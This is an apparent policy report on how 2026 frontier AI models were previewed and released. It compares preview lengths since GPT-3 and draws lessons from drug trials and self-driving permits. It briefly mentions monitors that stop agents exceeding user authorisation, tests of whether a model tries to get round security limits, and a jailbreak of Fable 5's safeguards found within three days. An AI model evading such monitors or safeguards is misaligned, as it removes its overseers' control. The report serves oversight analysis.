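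OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably and placed classifiers around it. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak attempts, the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help, compared with 59% for Sol. The classifiers had to catch the rest. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. A separate monitor watches the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems to go beyond what the user authorised. OpenAI warned that this could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

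OpenAI first released Astra on 3 September and opened it to paying customers a few days later, but did not present the interval as an experiment. It expected the safeguards to get in users' way more than it ultimately intended, and planned to adjust them after release. The staggered launch annoyed customers, and Altman called it "messy" the day after it began, after some subscribers found they could not use a model their plan was supposed to include. Notebookcheck reported that buying extra credits did not shorten the wait and that OpenAI offered compensation. The short rollout created a support problem and left little time to learn from the first users.

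OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported it would, and planned to give defenders access later through its Daybreak Blue scheme. Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon a limited release on 30 September that year and a wider one on 13 October.

### Trusted access programmes for defenders

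A company that has hand-picked 50 partners needs a procedure before it can admit thousands. When Anthropic released Fable, it promised a programme that security organisations could apply to join. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that there was no clear timeline (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). The expanded programme opened on 6 October, almost four months later.

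| Programme | Who can join | What members get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic), from April 2026 | Organisations chosen by Anthropic, about 50 at first and about 200 by June | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic), expanded October 2026 | Security teams that apply, at one of three levels | Fewer blocks on several models, including Mythos 5.1 |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI), as of July 2026 | People who verify their identity and organisations that apply | More of GPT-5.6's defensive abilities |
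| GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI), August 2026 | Vetted defenders | A less restricted version of Sol |

Glasswing's members moved to a level of the Cyber Verification Program called Specialized Access. Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as the public Fable 5.2, and a similar programme for life scientists. A researcher studying viruses, for example, may need answers about biology that Fable withholds, but not help with hacking.

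OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber because safeguards were hindering cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. Without a less-restricted version, a model's classifiers would most often block the people with the best reasons to use its security skills.

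Vetting applicants doesn't stop other people from using their accounts. News reports in 2026 described unauthorised access to Mythos. To reduce this kind of risk, OpenAI required individual members to log in with passkeys stored on a physical device, which a thief can't copy with a fake login page. A programme open to thousands of people will always admit some careless ones, and this rule limits the harm that can result. Members who had not set up these passkeys by 1 September would lose their special access.

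### The dispute over restricted releases

Supporters of the two-version arrangement argue that attackers can cause harm faster than maintainers can repair software. Only 14% of the reported serious flaws have been fixed, which supports keeping a tool that finds thousands of them from the general public. The low repair rate also weakens the claim that a head start solves the problem. If maintainers are short of time, finding more flaws earlier does little to protect users, and thieves could steal partners' records of unrepaired flaws. The restriction is justified if developers use the time to speed up repairs, as Anthropic began to do in June.

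Some security experts doubted that the evidence showed as big an advance as Anthropic described. Much of it came from Anthropic itself or from partners with early access, and the headline counts included the model's own estimates of severity. A count of flaws is also a poor guide to attacks, because many flaws are hard to exploit in practice. In June, Anthropic defended Fable by arguing that weaker models could find the same flaws, which gave sceptics another argument.

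Anthropic can reply that independent firms checked a large sample and confirmed most of it, and that the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic's June defence concerned one narrow technique and a few simple flaws, not everything Mythos could do. The doubts are therefore good reasons to discount the figure of 10,000, which outsiders could not check in May because most of the flaws were still secret, but weaker reasons to think the danger was invented.

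Critics also suspect that the preview was a publicity exercise. Axios noted that Anthropic went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. That timeline fits a marketing campaign, but it also fits a company that worked hard on safeguards while a competitor caught up. The way Anthropic ran the preview points more towards a safety motive, because it committed up to $100 million in credits, chose maintainers of important software as participants and said that wider access would depend on safeguards. That condition was vague, however, so critics can still argue that Anthropic opened access when it suited the business.

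Unequal access is a stronger objection. On 2 June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Repairs by large partners help only the people who use those partners' software, so the application-based programmes are a better answer. But their value depends on how quickly the companies process applications and whether small organisations can meet the requirements. The inequality grew in June, when American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before those in other countries.

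OpenAI also objected to the government's role, writing in its June announcement that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, defenders and foreign partners. In July it argued that blocking too much is itself a security risk, since attackers can turn to other models while defenders wait. This argument is sound for models that only match what is already available, but weaker for Astra. OpenAI itself delayed and restricted Astra, so it agreed that some people should wait and disagreed only about who should decide.

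The argument for involving the government is that a company earns money by opening access and suffers only part of the harm if it opens too early. But relying on the government is hard to defend if it acts as it did in June, when it gave no detailed reasons, followed no published standard and shut out everyone over a finding whose importance it had not yet established. It has also been inconsistent. In September, two months after the Commerce Department had lifted its controls, the Pentagon affirmed its own ban on Mythos, as Ruberry reported. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. OpenAI has also called for mandatory requirements, so both companies object mainly to improvised decisions. A law would also bind the companies, which could no longer change the conditions for a release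 a week before making it.

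## Choosing how long the preview lasts: the record from 2020 to 2026

Developers often don't know at the start how long a preview will last. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020, The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the private beta as free and two months long, but OpenAI kept the waitlist for more than 17 months. In 2026, OpenAI and Google each opened a flagship model to paying customers 13 days after the first partners got it. Whether previews have become shorter, as people often conclude from such comparisons, depends on how one counts and which products one compares.

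### Durations under one rule

Preview lengths in the table run from the first use by outsiders, excluding hired red teamers, to the day when anyone eligible could sign up or buy access. A launch limited to some countries or to one subscription plan counts as open if anyone there could subscribe.

| Product | Kind | First outside access | Open sign-up or sale | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API | Language model | 11 June 2020 | 18 November 2021 | 525 |
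| DALL·E 2 | Image generator | 6 April 2022 | 28 September 2022 | 175 |
| Bard | Chatbot | 6 February 2023 | 10 May 2023 | 93 |
| Bing Chat | Chatbot | 7 February 2023 | 4 May 2023 | 86 |
| Ernie Bot | Chatbot | 16 March 2023 | 31 August 2023 | 168 |
| GPT-4o voice mode | Speech | End of July 2024 | Late September 2024 | About 56 |
| Project Mariner | Browsing agent | December 2024 | May 2025 | About 160 |
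| Claude for Chrome | Browsing agent | 26 August 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 90 |
| Sora 2 app | Video generator | 30 September 2025 | End of October 2025 | About 30 |
| GPT-5.6 | Flagship language model | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Flagship language model | 3 September 2026 | By 8 September 2026 | 5 at most |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Flagship language model | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 |

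The current version of OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates the DALL·E 2 preview to March 2022, but an archived copy gives April. The current version also dates the paid beta to June, although OpenAI announced it on 20 July, so its months are probably one too early.

Bard's preview lasted only 50 days if counted from 21 March 2023, when Hsiao and Collins's *Try Bard and share your feedback* announced access for people in the United States and Britain. But Google had opened Bard to trusted testers on 6 February, according to a tweet from its chief executive that Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduced.

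TechRadar's *Bing AI chat is now open to all* gives 4 May 2023 as the day Microsoft dropped the waitlist for Bing's chatbot. The start date is less certain, because a user in India had complained about Microsoft's earlier chatbot, Sydney, on 23 November 2022. If Sydney was essentially the same product, the preview lasted at least 162 days.

Astra's figure is an upper limit. OpenAI's paying customers got the model within days, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows that businesses could also buy it through Amazon's cloud by 8 September.

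Three well-known intervals don't fit the rule:

| Interval | Days | Why it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, from announcement in February 2024 to launch in December | 298 | It starts with an announcement; OpenAI reported about nine months of use by artists |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5, April to June 2026 | 63 | It ends with a successor model, and some partners had used Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement |
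| Operator to ChatGPT agent, January to July 2025 | 175 | Any American who paid for the $200 plan could use Operator on its first day |

By the rule, the previews of Operator, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 lasted zero days. TestingCatalog (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 went straight to subscribers on 23 April 2026.

Other previews have not ended in general availability. OpenAI announced its Voice Engine test in March 2024, and 895 days later, in September 2026, customers still had to ask its sales staff whether they were eligible to clone voices. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws, for governments and trusted partners. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) found that Google had published no date for a general release. Google opened a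 newer version on 3 September, again only to vetted organisations.

Leaving out unfinished previews makes recent ones look shorter than they are. A preview that began in July 2026 appears in the table only if it ended by early December, so it can't have lasted more than about five months. GPT-3's preview lasted longer than that, so it would be missing if it had started that July. The table is also far from a random sample, since it covers famous products from large companies with public start and end dates.

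### Have previews shrunk?

The five previews that began before 2024 lasted a median of 168 days, and the three from 2026 lasted a median of 13. Much of that gap arises because the early previews introduced kinds of product that their developers had never sold before, while the 2026 ones introduced new versions of models that already had millions of users.

All three chatbots in the table date from 2023, so they can't show whether previews became shorter over the period. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier with no limited phase, which is the opposite of what would be expected if they were.

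Previews of flagship language models shortened most before 2026. GPT-3's preview lasted 525 days, but subscribers could use GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day of their release in early 2025, and GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 on the day of theirs in spring 2026. The short previews of GPT-5.6, Astra and Argon were therefore an increase from zero. The US government had asked for the GPT-5.6 preview. Riley (2026) reported in *Google’s new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that Google was taking part in a voluntary government process for early access to models, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect, wrote that capabilities at Argon's level required "a phased approach".

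New kinds of product still get longer previews. Claude for Chrome took 90 days to open to everyone on one paid plan, about as long as Bing Chat and Bard, although Operator had no limited phase. Video generators better support the claim that previews are getting shorter, since OpenAI's preview lasted about nine months for the first Sora and about one month for Sora 2. But this compares only two products from one company, and OpenAI already had experience with the first when it released the second.

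Some of the waiting also now happens before the preview. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Astra reached its first outside users 27 days later, a wait at least five times as long as the preview. Riley found that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the first outsiders got it. A developer can learn a lot from its own staff, but outsiders can't measure how long this internal stage lasted or compare it with earlier models.

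### Why flagship previews became short

Competition explains why companies want short previews better than it explains why preview lengths changed, because it was already intense in early 2023, when Bing and Bard stayed in preview for about three months. Hsiao (2023), in *What's ahead for Bard*, announced the end of Bard's waitlist six days after Microsoft dropped Bing's. Tech.co's *Google Scraps Bard AI Waitlist, Following Microsoft's Lead* treated the timing as a sign of fierce rivalry, but Google made the announcement at its annual developer conference, on a date fixed in advance. In 2026, Argon began its preview eight days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google reported 77.9% for Argon on one software engineering test, against 74.2% for Opus 5.5. A lead that small may not last long, so each week of restricted access uses up some of the time when the model is easiest to sell.

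More computing capacity probably helped shorten previews, and so did charging for use, as with DALL·E 2 in 2022. By 2026 developers could ration part of a service instead of all of it. OpenAI limited the fast version of GPT-5.6, for example. But capacity can't explain the length of that model's preview, because the government had requested the preview.

A company can avoid some waiting by spending more on automated testing. Before the preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI attacked its safeguards for what it called "multiple weeks". Finishing all of its automated red teaming in three weeks would have taken about 1,400 of the reference chips running continuously. Scaling up a team of human testers for three weeks is much harder. Automated testing helps most with faults that a machine can provoke on demand, such as jailbreaks, and least with changes in how people behave.

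Experience with earlier models explains the fall from GPT-3 to GPT-5.5 better than any of these. OpenAI built its filters and monitoring for GPT-3 while the preview was running, whereas a later model starts with safeguards that the developer has already used on its predecessors. OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February 2026. Experience doesn't fully explain why Astra had the shortest preview in the table. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level, so it should have had a longer preview than GPT-5.6 if only experience mattered. The weeks of delay beforehand partly explain the difference, since they let OpenAI prepare for the new danger, but OpenAI didn't learn from them how the extra safeguards would affect customers.

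Shorter gaps between models limit how long a preview is worth running. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, began the GPT-5.6 preview 64 days later and gave Astra to its first users 69 days after that. At that pace, seven newer models would appear during a preview as long as GPT-3's, and a successor would appear even during one as long as Bard's. But a limit of about two months would still allow previews much longer than 13 days, so the gap between models and the developer's experience are better at explaining why long previews ended than why current ones last exactly as long as they do.

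### Reports of compressed testing

A short preview matters less if thorough testing comes first. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with OpenAI's work, reported that the company had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with several months in the past. One GPT-4 tester recalled having six months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well, and OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

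Both accounts can be true. Automation shortens the time needed to run a fixed set of tests, so fewer days need not mean fewer tests. It helps less when an expert has to learn how a new model behaves, invent an attack and try again after the developer changes the model. The person who had six months with GPT-4 could repeat that cycle many times, while a tester with a few days might complete it once.

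Astra is the main counterexample since then, because OpenAI delayed it instead of compressing the work. Yet on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's first outside users, OpenAI wrote that it was still running a new wave of red teaming, though it judged that its safeguards already met its own standard for release. Continued testing is good practice, but any serious fault that took more than two days to find would have turned up after the preview began. Neither the 2025 reports nor OpenAI's reply gives expert hours per model, which would be a better measure than calendar days.

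### What 13 days can show

Developers can use a short preview to find common faults and measure how often safeguards block legitimate work. Bing's hostile replies became public within ten days, and users demonstrated attacks on OpenAI's Atlas browser within two days. If a fault takes four days to notice and two to fix, a thirteen-day preview leaves the developer a week to see whether the fix works. A fault that takes ten days to notice will probably reach the public before it is fixed.

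The preview has to use the product that the public will get. Riley reported that the defenders who tried Argon first had a version without its cybersecurity guardrails. They could judge how useful the model was for finding flaws, but not how often the guardrails would obstruct an ordinary programmer. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) notes that Google's claims about the public version's refusals came from Google's own tests. GPT-5.6's partners, by contrast, used the model with safeguards in place, and OpenAI wanted to hear their complaints about them.

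A 13-day preview gives defenders very little head start. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. At that pace, a flaw that a partner reported on the first day of the preview would be patched the day after the public launch, and users would still have to install the patch. Defenders keep a longer advantage only if the developer continues to restrict the strongest abilities after the rest of the model goes on sale, as OpenAI did with Astra.

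### Effects that only time reveals

Admitting more people can't reveal a harm that takes longer to appear than the preview lasts. If victims discover a fraud only when a card statement arrives 30 days later, a 13-day preview will show no cases, even with ten million users.

More often, the delay varies. Suppose a harm takes 60 days on average to become visible, with the same chance of appearing on each day. A preview in which everyone starts on the first day would reveal about 20% of the eventual cases after 13 days and 78% after 90. If people join at a steady rate during the 13 days, most have less time with the product, so the share falls to about 10%. The developer could compensate by recruiting ten times as many users, but only if it knew it was seeing a tenth of the cases.

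Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops through repeated use. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with about 1,000 people and published it in March 2025. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to report more loneliness and dependence. They chose how much to use it, so the link may partly reflect lonelier people talking to it more. The trial was twice as long as the GPT-5.6 preview, but four weeks can't show whether these feelings fade or deepen over a year. A developer would learn more about dependence by following 500 volunteers for six months than by watching 50,000 for two weeks. It should ask them about sleep, friends and time spent with other people, because someone who depends on a chatbot may still rate it highly.

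Slow fraud is hidden for different reasons. A romance scammer may send friendly messages for weeks before asking for money, and the victim may take months to report it. Official statistics come later still; the FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days will have lost the first half of a 60-day scheme by the time the scammer asks for money. Keeping a few risk signals for longer, such as a record that many accounts sent nearly identical affectionate messages, would help investigators and intrude less on users' privacy than keeping every conversation.

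Attackers need time and a motive. Researchers at Amazon found one way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch. Anthropic's browser agent looked nearly safe until professional red teamers wrote harder attacks for it the following year. Criminals rarely target a product with only a few hundred users, so lengthening a closed preview reveals almost nothing about the attacks they will later develop. The money is better spent on paying skilled attackers to test the product for as long as it is on sale.

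For slow effects that don't depend on attackers, the interval between the first group's access and the public's is what matters. If a developer keeps following its first users after launch, they stay ahead of the public by the length of the preview. With a 90-day interval, the developer can see what happens in the third month of use before anyone in the public reaches it. With a 13-day interval, it gets 13 days' warning, and millions of people may be nearly as far along when an effect appears in the first group.

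## Setting conditions for wider access: drug trials and self-driving permits as models

A fixed time limit is a poor condition for ending a preview, because the developer may not yet have the evidence it needs. Drug regulators and California's self-driving car regulators make wider access depend on evidence, which they check themselves. AI developers can borrow much from both systems, though some parts work only for products that don't change or that harm only their users.

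### How drug trials widen

Companies test a new drug on people in phases and use each phase to answer a different question. The table gives typical figures from *Step 3*, a guide by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell a drug in the United States.

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much can people tolerate, and with what immediate side effects? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
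| 2 | Does the drug seem to work, and is it safe enough to test further? | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it benefit patients, and what less common side effects does it have? | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |
| 4 | What happens once it is on sale? | Several thousand patients | Varies | Already approved |

At those rates, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through the first three phases.

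Before phase 1, the company sends the FDA its animal data and trial plans. The agency has 30 days to review them and can impose a "clinical hold", for example if participants would face unreasonable risks. Holds are rare. The company must also report serious side effects during the trials, so the FDA can step in later.

Before each trial, researchers write a protocol that sets who can join, how many people will take part, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. The most important choice is the primary endpoint, the result that decides whether the drug worked, such as deaths within a year. If researchers measured 20 unrelated outcomes and picked the best one afterwards, a useless drug would have a 64% chance of passing a 5% significance test on at least one. An AI developer can likewise pick the more favourable result if it waits until after a preview to decide whether to publish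 the model's approval rating or its rate of harmful replies.

A control group gets a placebo or an existing treatment, so researchers can distinguish the drug's effects from illnesses that patients would have had anyway. The painkiller rofecoxib went on sale in 1999. *Assessing short-term risk of ischemic stroke in relation to all prescribed medications* recounts that larger trials later showed it raised the risk of heart disease and strokes, and that it left the market. These conditions are common in older people, so no single case would have looked suspicious. A developer that finds distressed users in a preview has the same difficulty telling whether the product caused their distress, and a percentage rollout easily provides a control group.

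In many large trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. An independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. The board needs a stopping rule because repeated checks raise the chance of a false finding. If a drug had no effect, a board that checked five times and stopped at the first difference significant at the 5% level would wrongly find an effect about 14% of the time. Many trials therefore require much stronger evidence at early checks, such as a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials. Boards usually accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than because of benefit.

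### How many people must take a drug before approval

The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) reproduces a guideline, agreed by regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, on how many people should take a drug before it is approved. It covers drugs taken for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. About 1,500 people should have taken the drug, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three. Regulators don't expect these trials to measure harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

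The guideline calls for more evidence when animal tests or similar drugs suggest that harm may develop late, when the benefit is small, or when only a few of the people treated will benefit. By that reasoning, a developer should want more evidence for a voice generator meant for entertainment than for one that restores a patient's speech.

Many drugs are tested on fewer than 1,500 people before approval. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* found that 245 of 492 medicines approved in the EU between 2011 and 2023 had been tested on fewer than 1,000 people. More than half of these were for rare diseases, for which large trials may be impossible. The median number of people tested per medicine fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017.

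Trials of this size usually miss rare harms, as the antibiotic trovafloxacin showed. According to *Panx1 and drug discovery*, 140 of the 2.5 million patients treated with it developed serious liver problems, some needing a transplant, and the drug left the market soon after the reports in 1999. At that rate, about one patient in 18,000, a set of trials with 1,500 people would have had only an 8% chance of including at least one such case. A 95% chance would have required about 54,000 people. The true rate was probably higher, because doctors don't report every reaction.

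For this reason, regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Doctors and companies report suspected reactions, and regulators can add warnings, restrict a drug to certain patients or withdraw it. Approval therefore means that regulators judge a drug's known benefits to outweigh its known risks, although its rare risks have yet to be measured.

### California's permits for self-driving cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. The table describes the rules that applied when Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023.

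| Permit | What the company had to show | What it had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Earlier tests under controlled conditions, trained drivers and $5 million in insurance or an equivalent | Collisions within 10 days, and yearly figures on how often the driver or car ended self-driving |
| Driverless testing | Cars able to drive themselves in stated conditions, a link to a remote operator, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters | The same |
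| Deployment | Test results supporting the claim that the cars were safe in stated conditions, a data recorder and protection against hacking | Safety defects to the state, and crashes to a federal regulator |

A separate state body, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether companies can carry paying passengers. The permits can also limit where and when the cars drive. In 2021, the department allowed Cruise to deploy driverless cars only on certain streets, between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles an hour. On 10 August 2023, the commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated.

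On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It judged the cars unsafe for the public. It also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because the video that officials remembered seeing had ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The next month, its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

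Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so regulators could send the company back to an earlier stage without ending its research. The case also shows that a reporting rule depends on the regulator's ability to check the report. An outside monitor of an AI preview would need the original logs as well as the developer's summary.

In April 2025, the department proposed revised rules that would require at least 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Since 1 July 2026, a separate state law has let police issue notices to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which used to be difficult because there was no driver to ticket.

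### The limits of test driving

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were no worse, self-driving cars would have to go about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12½ years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

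A company therefore learns nothing useful about deaths from 50,000 miles of driving. It can find common faults, such as cars that stop in the road for no reason, which is a sensible purpose for an early stage. Waymo's cars had covered about 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, and the company compares them with human drivers on injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to count. An AI developer can likewise base its conditions on frequent warning signs, such as attempts by an agent to make an unauthorised payment, but it then has to show that these signs rise and fall with the harm.

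### What carries over to AI previews

Fixing conditions in advance is the easiest part of drug trials and self-driving permits to copy. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, recommend that US defence agencies write down the results they expect before testing a model, then compare them with the actual results. They would start with low-stakes tasks and unclassified information, and send a model back for laboratory testing if it behaved worryingly. They also warn that existing tests can find evidence that a model is unreliable but cannot show that it is reliable, much as with a background check on a person.

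A preview could also have outside monitors, such as a small board with access to the logs and the power to recommend a halt. Mandatory incident reports would work too, provided the threshold for reporting is low enough. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report any collision that caused damage, whoever was at fault. The threshold in its AI law, SB 53, is much higher, so the state will rarely hear about the small failures that come before a large one. A wider release can be reversed only while the model stays on the developer's own servers.

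Four features of drug trials don't carry over well to AI previews. One is that trials test a fixed product. A drug's chemistry is the same in phase 1 as in the pharmacy, whereas AI developers change a model's instructions, filters and tools during a preview, partly because previews are meant for fixing faults. Evidence from the first week may therefore not apply to later versions. Regulators already have partial solutions. Cruise needed fresh approval to run its self-driving cars at new hours, and makers of generic drugs need only show that their copy behaves like the original in the body. An AI developer could similarly list which changes require a new round of testing, such as a new model or a new tool, and which need only a comparison with the previous version.

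Drug trials also have a measurable dose, which AI previews usually lack. Phase 1 researchers can raise a dose milligram by milligram, but nobody knows whether an hour of flattery from a chatbot is worse than ten minutes of bad medical advice. Microsoft's limit on turns in Bing Chat was close to a dose limit, and it worked because the fault depended on the length of the conversation. For most faults, the content matters more.

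A drug trial tests a treatment for a defined medical condition, so researchers know whom to recruit and what counts as success. A general-purpose model may help one user write a sermon and another debug a bank's software, and no single measure of success covers both. This is a good reason to set conditions for access for each permitted use rather than for the whole model.

Finally, a drug mostly harms the person who agreed to take it. The pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged hadn't agreed to take part in a test, and most people who appear in deepfakes haven't agreed to that either. Testers' consent forms don't cover bystanders, so vehicle permits are a better model than drug trials for products that can harm them.

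### Writing an exit criterion

Suppose a developer has 500 people testing an agent that sends emails and wants to admit 5,000. "The agent is reliable enough" is not an exit criterion, because any result could satisfy it. A usable one would have these parts:

- **Measure:** emails sent to the wrong person, as a share of all emails the agent sends.
- **Limit:** fewer than one in 1,000, with 95% confidence.
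- **Evidence:** 3,000 emails without an error, about 4,700 with one error or 6,300 with two, counted across many users.
- **Version:** the count restarts if the developer changes the model or the rules for asking permission.
- **Judge:** someone who sees the logs and doesn't answer to the head of the product.
- **Failure:** the agent goes back to drafting emails for users to send.

The developer should also decide how many times it will check. If it keeps checking until the figures pass, the chance of approving an agent whose true error rate is at the limit will rise above 5%. Monitoring boards need stopping rules for the same reason. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing in advance one sample size and the number of errors it would tolerate.

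Without the rule that restarts the count, a developer can fix each error, declare it irrelevant and pass with a record that combines results from several different products. This is also the rule a busy company will most want to drop.

### How close company practice has come

In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described a policy in which companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one and prepare to pause if the safeguards are missing. Several companies have since published such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, so even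 the highest scorer could have done substantially better by using practices from other companies' frameworks.

The weakest areas included the ones that matter most for an exit criterion. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing, and it was often unclear who could veto a release. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. The wording still matters because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and a commitment that only says a company "may consider" pausing is hard to break.

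OpenAI has changed its rules most visibly since then. Under its April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had added a mandatory test of whether GPT-6 Astra behaved as intended, to be done before more staff could use the model.

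OpenAI's November 2026 policy turned this into three stages: research, use by staff, and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that a safety review of both the model and its safeguards must come before each move to the next stage. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round security limits and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor. Before release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes a system card and reviews the warnings that monitoring produced during staff use. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

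This is a phased system, and it improves on rules that begin at public release because it also covers staff use. Its main weakness compared with a drug trial is that the company runs the tests, judges the results and owns the product. The board committee is a partial check because it can require changes or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", as quoted by the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026). The committee is more credible for having used its power, though it is still part of OpenAI's own structure.

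Outside monitors have also begun work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which determine whether a monitoring board is independent. Like such a board, the assessors depend on the company for access. If a drug company ignores its board's advice, a regulator can refuse to approve the drug, but OpenAI has no regulator with that power over its products.

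OpenAI has also adopted the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants already have to write them. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that an AI safety case can use: the model lacks a dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it has one, or the model is unlikely to try to cause harm. For hacking, OpenAI can no longer make the first argument about Astra, so its case has to rest on safeguards and behaviour, which are harder to test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September and acknowledged that the way new abilities emerge makes safety cases harder to write for AI than for aviation. This means the company has so far committed itself to the method without a standard for passing.

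### Should a regulator approve AI releases?

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2017. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more detailed version, "release gate regulation", which would develop out of existing duties to report tests. Independent bodies would first take over some of the testing. Regulators could then decide whether a company may release a high-risk model, and could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training first. Belfield would apply these rules only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt small developers, and would enforce them through access to advanced chips.

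Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. Training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, they said, so a regulator would have to police more and more developers, while the licences would protect the largest companies from competition. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe, because its safety depends on what people do with it.

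Howard's objection applies more strongly to a single approval for all uses than to approval of particular abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown security flaws. The falling cost of training is a serious problem for a permanent barrier, but delaying the most capable models for some months could still give defenders time. Concentration is a real danger, and Lehane, whose company would be among the protected ones, wants the rules to cover only a handful of laboratories.

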